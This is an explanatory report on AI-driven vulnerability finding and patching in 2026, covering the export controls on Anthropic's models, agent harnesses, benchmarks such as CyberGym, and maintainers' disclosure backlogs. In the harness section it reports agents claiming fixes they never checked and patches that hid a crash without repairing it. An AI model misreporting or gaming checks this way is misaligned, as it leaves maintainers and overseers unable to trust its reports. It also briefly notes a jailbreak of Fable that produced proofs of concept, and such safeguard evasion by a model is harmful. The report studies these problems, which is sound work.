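On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a letter from the US government requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied wherever the person was and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

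The government feared that users could jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable write proofs of concept, which maintainers use to confirm a flaw. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account. However, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, also described the prompts as supporting defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed Stamos's letter asking the government to reverse the decision.

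Some defenders lost more access than others. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA learned it would no longer get the access it had been promised. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* concludes that the pattern followed the export rule rather than merit, and that Anthropic had wide discretion over who kept the preview. In South Korea, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the national internet security agency had joined Glasswing ten days earlier. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) reports that they had credentials but had not yet started using the model. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to systems it was evaluating, according to TechSpot.

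On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American companies and federal agencies. Digital Policy Alert records that the government ended the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 then returned worldwide, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 was at first limited to selected American organisations, while partners abroad had to wait. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

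The direct harm was probably small, because defenders still had Anthropic's other models and GPT-5.5, and the controls lasted only 18 days. But Anthropic had expected rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so 18 days was 5 to 10 percent of the lead its partners could expect, and foreign partners lost more.

A second supplier only partly fixes the weakness this episode exposed, because OpenAI was subject to the same government. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could slow patching and split teams that include foreign engineers (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Ha Jung-woo, a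 former presidential adviser on AI in South Korea, concluded from the episode that countries need their own capabilities.

Few small defenders can build their own model, but they can reduce the harm from losing access to one by using scarce access for patches and tests, which remain useful afterwards, rather than for daily monitoring. An open-weight model on the defender's own computers is a useful backup because no developer can switch it off remotely. Stamos thought Chinese open-weight models were not far behind Fable at analysing flaws. A backup also helps with routine interruptions. For example, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and any defender who has built a tool on it will have to move to another model by then.

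## How AI bug-finding works and what it has found

Defenders with access to a strong model still need a harness to search a program for flaws, because a model by itself only produces text. A harness is software that gives the model code to read, lets it run tools and checks its results. A model working this way is called an agent. The harness can matter as much as the model. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses on the same programs and with the same budget. The model found and fixed a flaw in 10.6% of attempts with one harness and 5.4% with the other, which used up the model's limited working memory by loading whole files when it needed only a few lines.

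### The working loop

Suppose a security firm runs a harness on Pixread. The harness first chooses which code to check, starting with files that handle data from strangers, so it selects the code that opens uploaded pictures early and the code that prints the help text last. Each agent gets a small area of the code, and dozens can work at once.

An agent reads its area of the code and suspects a flaw, for example that Pixread trusts the size written in a picture. It traces the size back through the program to see whether an earlier check rejects false values. If it finds no such check, it builds a test picture and opens it in a copy of Pixread on an isolated machine. If nothing goes wrong, the agent adjusts the picture or drops the idea.

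The harness then requires the agent to demonstrate the flaw. For memory errors like Pixread's, it usually uses a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. A sanitizer's crash report is better evidence than the agent's own account, since Shi and colleagues found agents claiming to have fixed a flaw without checking.

Ten agents may find the same missing check using ten different pictures, so the harness compares the crashes and merges duplicates. It also rates each flaw's severity, which models do less well than recognising real flaws. Anthropic reports that of 1,752 open-source findings Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that severe.

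Finally, an agent drafts a patch, confirms that the test picture no longer causes a crash, and runs the project's tests to see whether anything else broke. Shi and colleagues found a few bad patches that passed these checks by blocking the crash where it appeared without fixing the underlying mistake, so a person who knows the code still needs to read the patch.

### How agents differ from fuzzers

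A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Each attempt takes very little computing time, and a crash is strong evidence of a bug. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects since 2016.

Fuzzing's weakness is that the fuzzer does not understand the code. If every Pixread file must begin with the same eight bytes, random data will pass that check about once in 18 quintillion tries. Fuzzers therefore start from valid pictures, alter them slightly, and keep the versions that reach new parts of the program. They can still run a flawed line many times without hitting the value that makes it fail. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool, in a line that automated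 tests had run five million times. An agent can read such a line, work out which value would break it, and build one file to test that value.

Fuzzers also depend on crashes, so they miss flaws that don't cause one, such as a login form that accepts a blank password. Agents can find these flaws. Anthropic's public list includes a login bypass in Rocket.Chat, a messaging server. A sanitizer cannot confirm this kind of flaw, so the harness needs a different demonstration, such as a test account that reads data it should not be able to see.

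### What the developers' own searches have found

An early example is Google's Big Sleep, an agent developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's vulnerability research team. In 2024 it found a flaw in the SQLite database, which SQLite's developers fixed before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 Big Sleep findings in open-source software. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced that October, focuses on repairing flaws. Google said it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one. That is a small number compared with the counts of candidate bugs that developers now publish, but finished fixes are far more valuable to users.

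OpenAI's agent, Aardvark, also dates from October 2025. It studies a project to work out what an attacker would want, checks each new code change, tests suspected flaws in isolation and proposes patches. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. In March 2026 Aardvark became Codex Security. By June it had scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 codebases, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, or about two per codebase, and OpenAI's software had automatically classed over 500,000 as fixed. The count marked by people is better evidence, because flagged code can also disappear for unrelated reasons, such as a rewrite.

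By February 2026, Anthropic's red team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 flaws in open-source code, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security*. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) counts 37,966 candidate flaws found by its models in the year to 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid.

The rate for all findings is probably lower than that, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first. Findings counted as "valid" also include real flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, including 3,225 findings without outside review, and knew of 629 patches. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how OSS Scanner has also been sending out unreviewed reports since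 October.

None of these results was reported with the cost of the search. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did measure cost in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* recounts that in the summer of 2024 one entrant found and patched a real flaw in SQLite on its own. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws.

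DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Each task was a body of code to search, so this is not a price per flaw, but it is far less than the $20,000 or so that Alpha-Omega paid for an audit in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the finalists model credits in grants of $50,000 per team, enough for about 330 tasks at the average cost. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, which gave the credits an unusually lasting result for the money. Pixread's maintainers could run one of these systems today with whichever model they can afford.

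### CyberGym

CyberGym (Wang et al.) is the benchmark developers cite most often when they compare models' security skills. It contains 1,507 already patched flaws from 188 open-source projects. CyberGym gives the agent the code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one, because an input that crashes both may have hit a different flaw.

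CyberGym measures whether an agent can reproduce a flaw from a description that reveals roughly where the flaw is and what causes it, which is closer to triage than to discovery. Reproduction is still demanding. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best result without extra reasoning time was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a smaller sample with more time to reason. According to hugobowne's *CyberGym*, Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 51% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Mythos Preview reached 83% in April 2026, and the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June. Several companies now claim more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

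The models' training data may have included some of these flaws. Wang and colleagues compared four models' results on flaws published before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference. But the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, and current models' training data probably runs past that date, so researchers can't repeat the comparison for them.

Top scores on CyberGym no longer show much about which model is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and depthfirst warns that a gap between 90% and 95% may only reflect tuning to the benchmark. Because depthfirst is a security company with its own internal tests, it has some interest in moving customers away from CyberGym, but Epoch AI also considers the benchmark nearly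 saturated.

Finding a flaw without a description is much harder. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the CyberGym flaws with descriptions and 3.5% without. CyberGym-E2E, a newer benchmark from the same research group, tests whether agents can find, demonstrate and fix flaws. In one version, the agent gets an input that triggers the flaw and the resulting crash report, and only has to write the patch. In the other, it gets only the program and has to do all three steps. The agents had 90 minutes and, except where the table notes otherwise, $10 of model use per task.

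| Model | Patches a flaw it is shown | Finds and patches a flaw unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier, smaller set of tasks) | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |

The scores for patching barely differ, while the scores for unaided work more than triple from the first row to the last. Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck. That can be true even though maintainers report that findings arrive faster than they can deal with them, because the benchmark gives an agent full marks when the crash is gone and the tests pass. The agent doesn't have to persuade a maintainer, fix older versions or publish an advisory.

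GPT-5.4's result implies a cost of at most $15 per flaw found and fixed, far below the $500 per finding in this report's earlier examples. But every program in the benchmark contains at least one known flaw that a sanitizer can detect. In current, well-tested software, an agent will often find nothing. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects in 2025, it found 22 new flaws, about one for every 20 projects.

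### Firefox

Mozilla's search for bugs in its Firefox browser is the best-documented of the Glasswing era. It began in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which scanned nearly 6,000 source files and produced 112 separate reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as security flaws, 14 of high severity, and fixed them in Firefox 148, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

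The search with Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150. daily.dev's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 152 other security flaws in its April releases, for a total of 423. About two-thirds of the flaws in each search were high severity, which suggests that the second search found more flaws, but not more severe ones.

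Mozilla's engineers built their harness on their existing fuzzing system. It ran many jobs at once on temporary virtual machines, each aimed at a particular part of the browser. The agents wrote and ran test cases, which confirmed real flaws and filtered out false ones before an engineer reviewed them. The same system then removed duplicates and tracked each flaw through triage and patching to release. The improved quality of AI-written reports surprised the team. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that a few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known such reports as "unwanted slop".

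Some of the flaws had survived more than two decades of testing, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*. Yet Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. The AI's advantage was speed, since no human team could have found so many in that time.

Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs in Firefox, but they don't have 271 separate entries in the public CVE catalogue. *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*, a blog post, counts only three CVEs that Mozilla explicitly credits to Mythos Preview. Browser makers often group many internally discovered memory errors under one CVE, so the low count doesn't by itself show that the 271 figure is exaggerated. The post also notes that some of the 271 were weaknesses in a second line of defence, which an attacker could use only together with another flaw.

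The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the improvement in the model either, because Mozilla was also developing its harness during those months and ran a larger search. A controlled test would give both models the same harness, code and budget.

### The partners' 10,000 flaws

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Anthropic said that most partners had found hundreds each. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The 10,000 total does not include the open-source findings on Anthropic's dashboard.

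Anthropic did not publish a list. It cited the usual rules of coordinated disclosure and said details would have put users at risk. This was a good reason in May, but it is weaker for flaws whose patches have been out for months.

The severity ratings are the most doubtful part of the claim. Anthropic did not say whether the partners' total of 10,000 relied on the model's own ratings or on ratings the partners' engineers had checked. If it relied on the model's own, and those were as inflated as in the open-source search, about 6,200 would actually be high or critical. If the engineers had checked them, no such discount applies. The partners' experience of false alarms also varied. Cloudflare thought the model did better than human testers, while the security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives across several models, though the rate fell as the models learned about its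 systems, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

Outsiders can check the total only indirectly. Epoch AI counted high and critical CVEs, which are public records, for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits Anthropic's account, but Epoch AI notes that spending on searches also rose sharply in those weeks, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone. Older models might therefore have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

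Anthropic offers a stronger check for its own open-source findings. It publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and had published 7,349 by early November. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single letter of the text changes the code completely. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not rewritten the finding since. However, the dates come from Anthropic's own records, and a hash proves only that a description existed, not that the flaw was real. For evidence that the flaws were real, outsiders can look to the 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories that maintainers and cataloguers have assigned. There is no comparable record for the partners' 10,000 findings.

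### Was the strongest model needed?

Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, critics were already citing an experiment with much smaller models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one model that cost 11 cents per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the price of Mythos Preview. The second flaw, in OpenBSD, was subtler, and only one model explained it fully, while another labelled the code safe.

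Fort works for AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws, and argues that the harness and the expertise behind it matter more than the model. He acknowledges that the experiment's main limit is that he had already picked out the right code. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models got hints about what sort of flaw to look for.

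Choosing the passage removes most of the difficulty, partly because whole programs contain so much harmless code. The typical program in CyberGym-E2E has about 600,000 lines, or 12,000 functions of 50 lines each. Suppose that 10 of the functions are flawed, and that a model flags all 10 but also flags a share *f* of the 11,990 sound ones. The share of its reports that are real is then

10 ÷ (10 + 11,990 × *f*).

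If the model wrongly flags 10% of safe functions (*f* = 10%), it produces 1,209 reports, and fewer than 1% are real bugs. Checking them at four hours each would take one person well over two years. If *f* is 0.1%, the model produces 22 reports, and nearly half are real. A test that shows the model only a flawed function doesn't measure *f*, so a model that called every function dangerous would get a perfect score.

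After a reader raised this, Fort tested six of the models on the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, running each version three times per model. They recognised the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but correctly passed the repaired code in only 6 of 18. Repaired code is probably harder to judge than ordinary code because it looks almost the same as the flawed version, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms in normal use. Even so, maintainers could not use most of these models without a way to filter the results.

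A second difficulty is that the safety of a passage can depend on code elsewhere. The Pixread line that copies a picture's bytes would be harmless if every function that calls this code had already checked the size. A model can't determine this from that line alone, so an agent has to search the whole program for those functions and follow the data through them.

AISLE then tried the harder task of scanning code without telling the model where to look. *System Over Model* describes the simple harness it used, which found the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the one in the first experiment, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. An outside test was less conclusive. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the published harness over about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but a second run made that less clear.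 The 50 files also came from the right part of the system, so the search was much narrower than a scan of all of FreeBSD. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes another replication, in which a researcher reproduced showcase findings using commercial models and a specialised harness. All these researchers knew there was something to find, which makes it easier to keep going after a failed run.

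In more recent tests, cheap models are better value when the task is small. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests how well models find and patch security bugs. The leading model in November solved 80.4% of the tests at $3.66 each. GPT-6 Luna solved 76.3% at 13 cents each, so a defender could run it 28 times as often for the same money.

The CyberGym-E2E results show that stronger models do better at unaided search, although a larger budget makes up part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 37.9% to 62.6% when it could spend more than $10 per task. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a clear leap in Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not determine how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Mythos Preview's more certain advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement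 of which flaws matter. The curl project is a useful test because other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

So most of the published finds probably did not require the strongest model, if somebody had built a good harness and could pay for a wide search. The value of a better model depends on who has to check the results. A security company with its own harness and staff can run a cheap model many times and filter out the mistakes. Pixread's maintainers would gain much more from a model that is rarely wrong, because each false alarm takes up part of their weekend.

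## From reported flaw to installed fix

Even if a model finds a flaw in Pixread quickly, websites stay exposed until the maintainers release a patch and each site installs it. Findings wait in several queues before that happens, and Anthropic's dashboard of open-source findings is the fullest public record of those queues. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* summarises the May figures below, which are from the dashboard's launch.

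| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted | Not counted |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as all the distinct crashes and hypotheses Claude produced, before any triage, so a candidate may not be a real vulnerability.

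Most candidates are waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic uses six outside security firms to reproduce each finding and judge how serious it is. By early October, reviewers had checked about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates, or 21%. A month later the share was 17%, because the models had added roughly 9,000 candidates while people reviewed a few hundred. About 28,000 candidates had not been sent to a firm or directly to a maintainer. At the earlier pace of about 1,000 reviews a month, reviewing them would take more than two years.

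Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, but findings that have passed review are also waiting to be reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had passed 1,862 of those on to maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so must be flaws that somebody had already reported, but Anthropic says many are real bugs it has not had the capacity to report. It also considers how many reports a project already has before sending more. Hiring more reviewers would therefore mostly increase the number of confirmed flaws that maintainers have not heard about.

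The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had responded to 91% of all reports in May but only 71% in November. The fall is exaggerated because some of the later reports had only just arrived, but Anthropic also links the lower rate to the growing volume of reports that maintainers receive from all sources.

### What share gets fixed?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the same November update and calls the results "damning". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some incentive to show that a developer's own list falls short, though anyone can repeat most of its counts. Its researcher, Patrick Garrity, found 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger, the list of hashes that Anthropic publishes beside its totals, while Anthropic's total is 629. The share of flaws fixed ranges from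 0.6% to 12%, depending on which figures one divides.

| Question | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many candidates does the ledger mark as fixed? | 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% |
| How many candidates have maintainers patched, by Anthropic's total? | 629 ÷ 37,966 | 1.7% |
| How many ledger entries does Anthropic mark as fixed? | 217 ÷ 7,349 | 3% |
| How many reported flaws have maintainers patched? | 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12% |

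The two shares of all candidates mainly measure Anthropic's backlog, since maintainers can't fix a flaw they don't know about. They are more useful for estimating how many of the flaws a similar model could find are still unfixed, which is nearly all of them. The 3% is the least useful figure. VulnCheck describes the 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", but an entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic has notified the maintainer, and some entries are duplicates or withdrawn findings. The 12% is the best measure of how well maintainers are coping.

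Both counts of fixes come from the same update, so timing can't explain why Anthropic's total is almost three times the ledger's. The most likely reason is that details of a finding appear in the ledger only when its disclosure period ends, while the total includes every patch Anthropic knows of. Careless record-keeping may also contribute. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found a similar gap in September, with 421 patches in the total and 202 in the ledger. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's lists of CVEs didn't match each other.

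The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between the September and November updates. By Anthropic's total, maintainers patched 208 flaws in that time, which is still few compared with the number of new findings.

VulnCheck also seems to misread the duplicates, which rose from two to about 1,670 between its two reviews, as flaws that somebody else found first while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic uses the label for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. That still reflects badly on Anthropic, which says it had already reported many of the duplicates, so some maintainers must have triaged the same flaw more than once. Garrity has better evidence of the drawbacks of waiting, which is that maintainers had already patched 18 of the revealed findings by the time Anthropic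 told them.

VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, compared with the 230 on the dashboard, by also searching advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. Its count of catalogued flaws is probably more complete, but some of those flaws may not be patched, since a flaw can get a CVE number before it has a fix. The 442 are about 0.5% of the CVEs published in 2026 up to early November, so most of the year's extra work for maintainers came from other people's searches.

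### How long maintainers take

The 12% figure combines reports that maintainers have had for months with ones that arrived last week. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. By November the first reason no longer applied to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed just 39% of them in more than five months. The real figure could be higher only if Anthropic has missed many unannounced patches or later removed many of those early reports as duplicates.

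Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. Of the 530 high- or critical-severity findings that Anthropic had reported by May, maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. They had patched 22 of the other 1,066 findings, or 2%. A low overall rate is less worrying if most of the unfixed flaws are minor.

Claude and the maintainers often disagree about how severe a flaw is. Among the ledger entries both had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Maintainers who expect this gap will give less weight to reports marked "critical".

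Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs that have been patched, so it leaves out the ones that take longest.

These rates exclude companies that repair their own code, so they leave out Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes and any fixes Glasswing's other partners have made for the 10,000 flaws they found. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security scanner patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, over three times as many as the dashboard showed open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic convincingly explains the difference by noting that a company's engineers can change their own code, while an outside finder has to go through coordinated disclosure with people who are often volunteers.

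### What curl made of 45 reports

VulnCheck also cites evidence from curl, which joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner at the end of October. By VulnCheck's count, curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of the 34 reports published so far were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and left nine undecided. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), published nine days later, contains the project's initial verdict on the whole batch.

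All the reports arrived in one automated email on 5 November, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, and 23 ordinary bugs. The maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

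Only 11% of the reports described a vulnerability, but 91% described a real problem in the code. The 91% is close to the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic's outside reviewers judge valid, which includes bugs maintainers may never fix. VulnCheck argues that curl's verdict casts doubt on the 94.2%. The figure seems roughly right, but of very little use to a maintainer deciding which reports are urgent.

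curl's well-searched code is also a hard test, and the project had recently raised its bar for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up a much larger share of this batch than of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year, 80% compared with about 43%. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but far too eager to call things vulnerabilities.

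Stenberg filed the reports one by one over several days to ease the load on the team. If each took four hours to assess, the 45 reports took 180 hours, or 36 hours for each minor vulnerability found. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still open and nobody had analysed the 23 ordinary ones. Many were problems that no user had ever run into. Stenberg was glad to have the bugs reported, but thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

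### Do maintainers want more reports or fewer?

Some people who object to AI have told the curl project to ignore reports made with it. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that a flaw is just as dangerous to users when a model finds it, and that some of curl's developers also sell support, which obliges them to deliver secure releases. The project had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the preceding months, all involving some use of AI. Reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring. Stenberg was now annoyed by the length of the reports, which each ran to hundreds of lines and often repeated themselves, but reporters now routinely include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of their job.

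Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Others wanted all the findings at once, and by May Anthropic had sent out 1,129 without further assessment, of which its model rated 175 as high or critical severity. Both requests make sense. A project with paid staff may prefer to receive reports immediately and check them itself, while two volunteers who already have forty open reports don't benefit from receiving more.

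Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, says the service solves a problem of Anthropic's own and may also solve the maintainers' problem, depending on how much time they have. Pixread's maintainers would probably be wise to wait before enrolling. A project that has cleared its serious flaws and has a few spare hours each week would get a free audit of a kind that used to cost thousands of dollars.

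### Sending patches with the reports

Patch the Planet, the joint effort of OpenAI and Trail of Bits, is designed for maintainers who are short of time. Each engagement starts with a conversation about what the project needs. According to OpenAI, engineers reproduce every security finding, remove duplicates and correct severity ratings before maintainers see the findings, and the maintainers decide what goes into their code.

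Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, the team proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 of them. The team also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were already closed with a fix. These counts leave out private reports but include work that has little to do with vulnerabilities, such as new tests and a clearer confirmation message on the site that distributes Python packages. Some maintainers preferred to write their own fixes. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged eight within hours of getting the reports.

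The totals had grown a lot by early November, as listed in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*:

| Patch the Planet | Number | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 72 | |
| Issues reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Issues awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patches written | 679 | 33% |
| Patches merged | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had merged 70% of the patches they were offered, which suggests that the patches are good. The merged share of all issues, 23%, is almost double the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. The comparison somewhat favours Patch the Planet, because it counts a fix once a maintainer merges it, and users get the fix only with the project's next release. Its issues may also include easier ones than Anthropic's. But the most obvious difference between the two programmes is that Patch the Planet has an engineer do the triage and repair, which very likely helps.

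Two-thirds of the issues still had no patch, even though Patch the Planet set out to write patches and had a specialist firm behind it. The programme reached 72 projects in four and a half months. At that rate, it would need about 50 years to cover the 10,000 critical projects that Alpha-Omega hopes to help.

The maintainers Trail of Bits quotes are enthusiastic, and though praise is to be expected on the company's own website, they give specific reasons. One project had already been through an audit and many AI scans, yet Trail of Bits found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another maintainer was delighted to hand triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. A third liked the findings but expected to need a while to get through them all.

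A large emergency takes longer even with this much help. OpenAI says the coalition behind October's PHP patches worked on them for two months.

#### Can models write the patches?

If models could produce patches that maintainers trust, the shortage of engineers would matter much less, but results so far are mixed. Many of curl's 45 reports came with a suggested patch, and a few were almost exactly what the project needed. More often, a person had to work through the overlong report and write the fix. One Patch the Planet maintainer said that the patches had needed only minor tweaks, but an engineer had handled those patches first. The backwards report at curl is a good reason not to merge a model's patch unread, because a maintainer in a hurry could have introduced a vulnerability while believing that they had removed one.

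Better instructions may be the easiest improvement. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. For the maintainers of Python's main cryptography library, false alarms fell dramatically once models had the project's written guidance on what it treats as a vulnerability and how it ranks severity. Trail of Bits recommends adding a file to the code that points AI agents to this guidance. Pixread's maintainers could write one in a weekend, and every later search by a stranger's model might waste less of their time, provided the stranger's tool reads the file.

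#### Would more money for people help?

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls the $12.5 million in joint grants a genuine start and wants similar support for other open-source funds. Money helps most if it pays people who can finish a repair. Because so many confirmed findings are still unreported, Anthropic would probably do more good by spending its next dollar on patches than on further reviews.

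### A 30-day deadline

Anthropic will soon give maintainers much less time before it publishes details of the flaws it reports. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days if the flaw is critical or high severity and 45 days otherwise, down from a limit of 90 days. Maintainers who are making progress may ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic takes the finding to an outside coordinator.

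A shorter period leaves less time for rediscovery and puts more pressure on slow suppliers, but it can't give a volunteer more hours. If a project has *B* open reports and fixes *m* of them a week, it needs *B/m* weeks to clear them, so it can meet a deadline of *D* weeks only if

*B* ≤ *m* × *D*.

Suppose Pixread's maintainers fix one flaw each weekend. They could fix 12 flaws within a 90-day deadline but only four within 30 days. If they received 45 reports at once, as curl did, they would need most of a year. Anthropic would then have to publish details of unpatched flaws, which would help attackers, or keep granting exceptions, which would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

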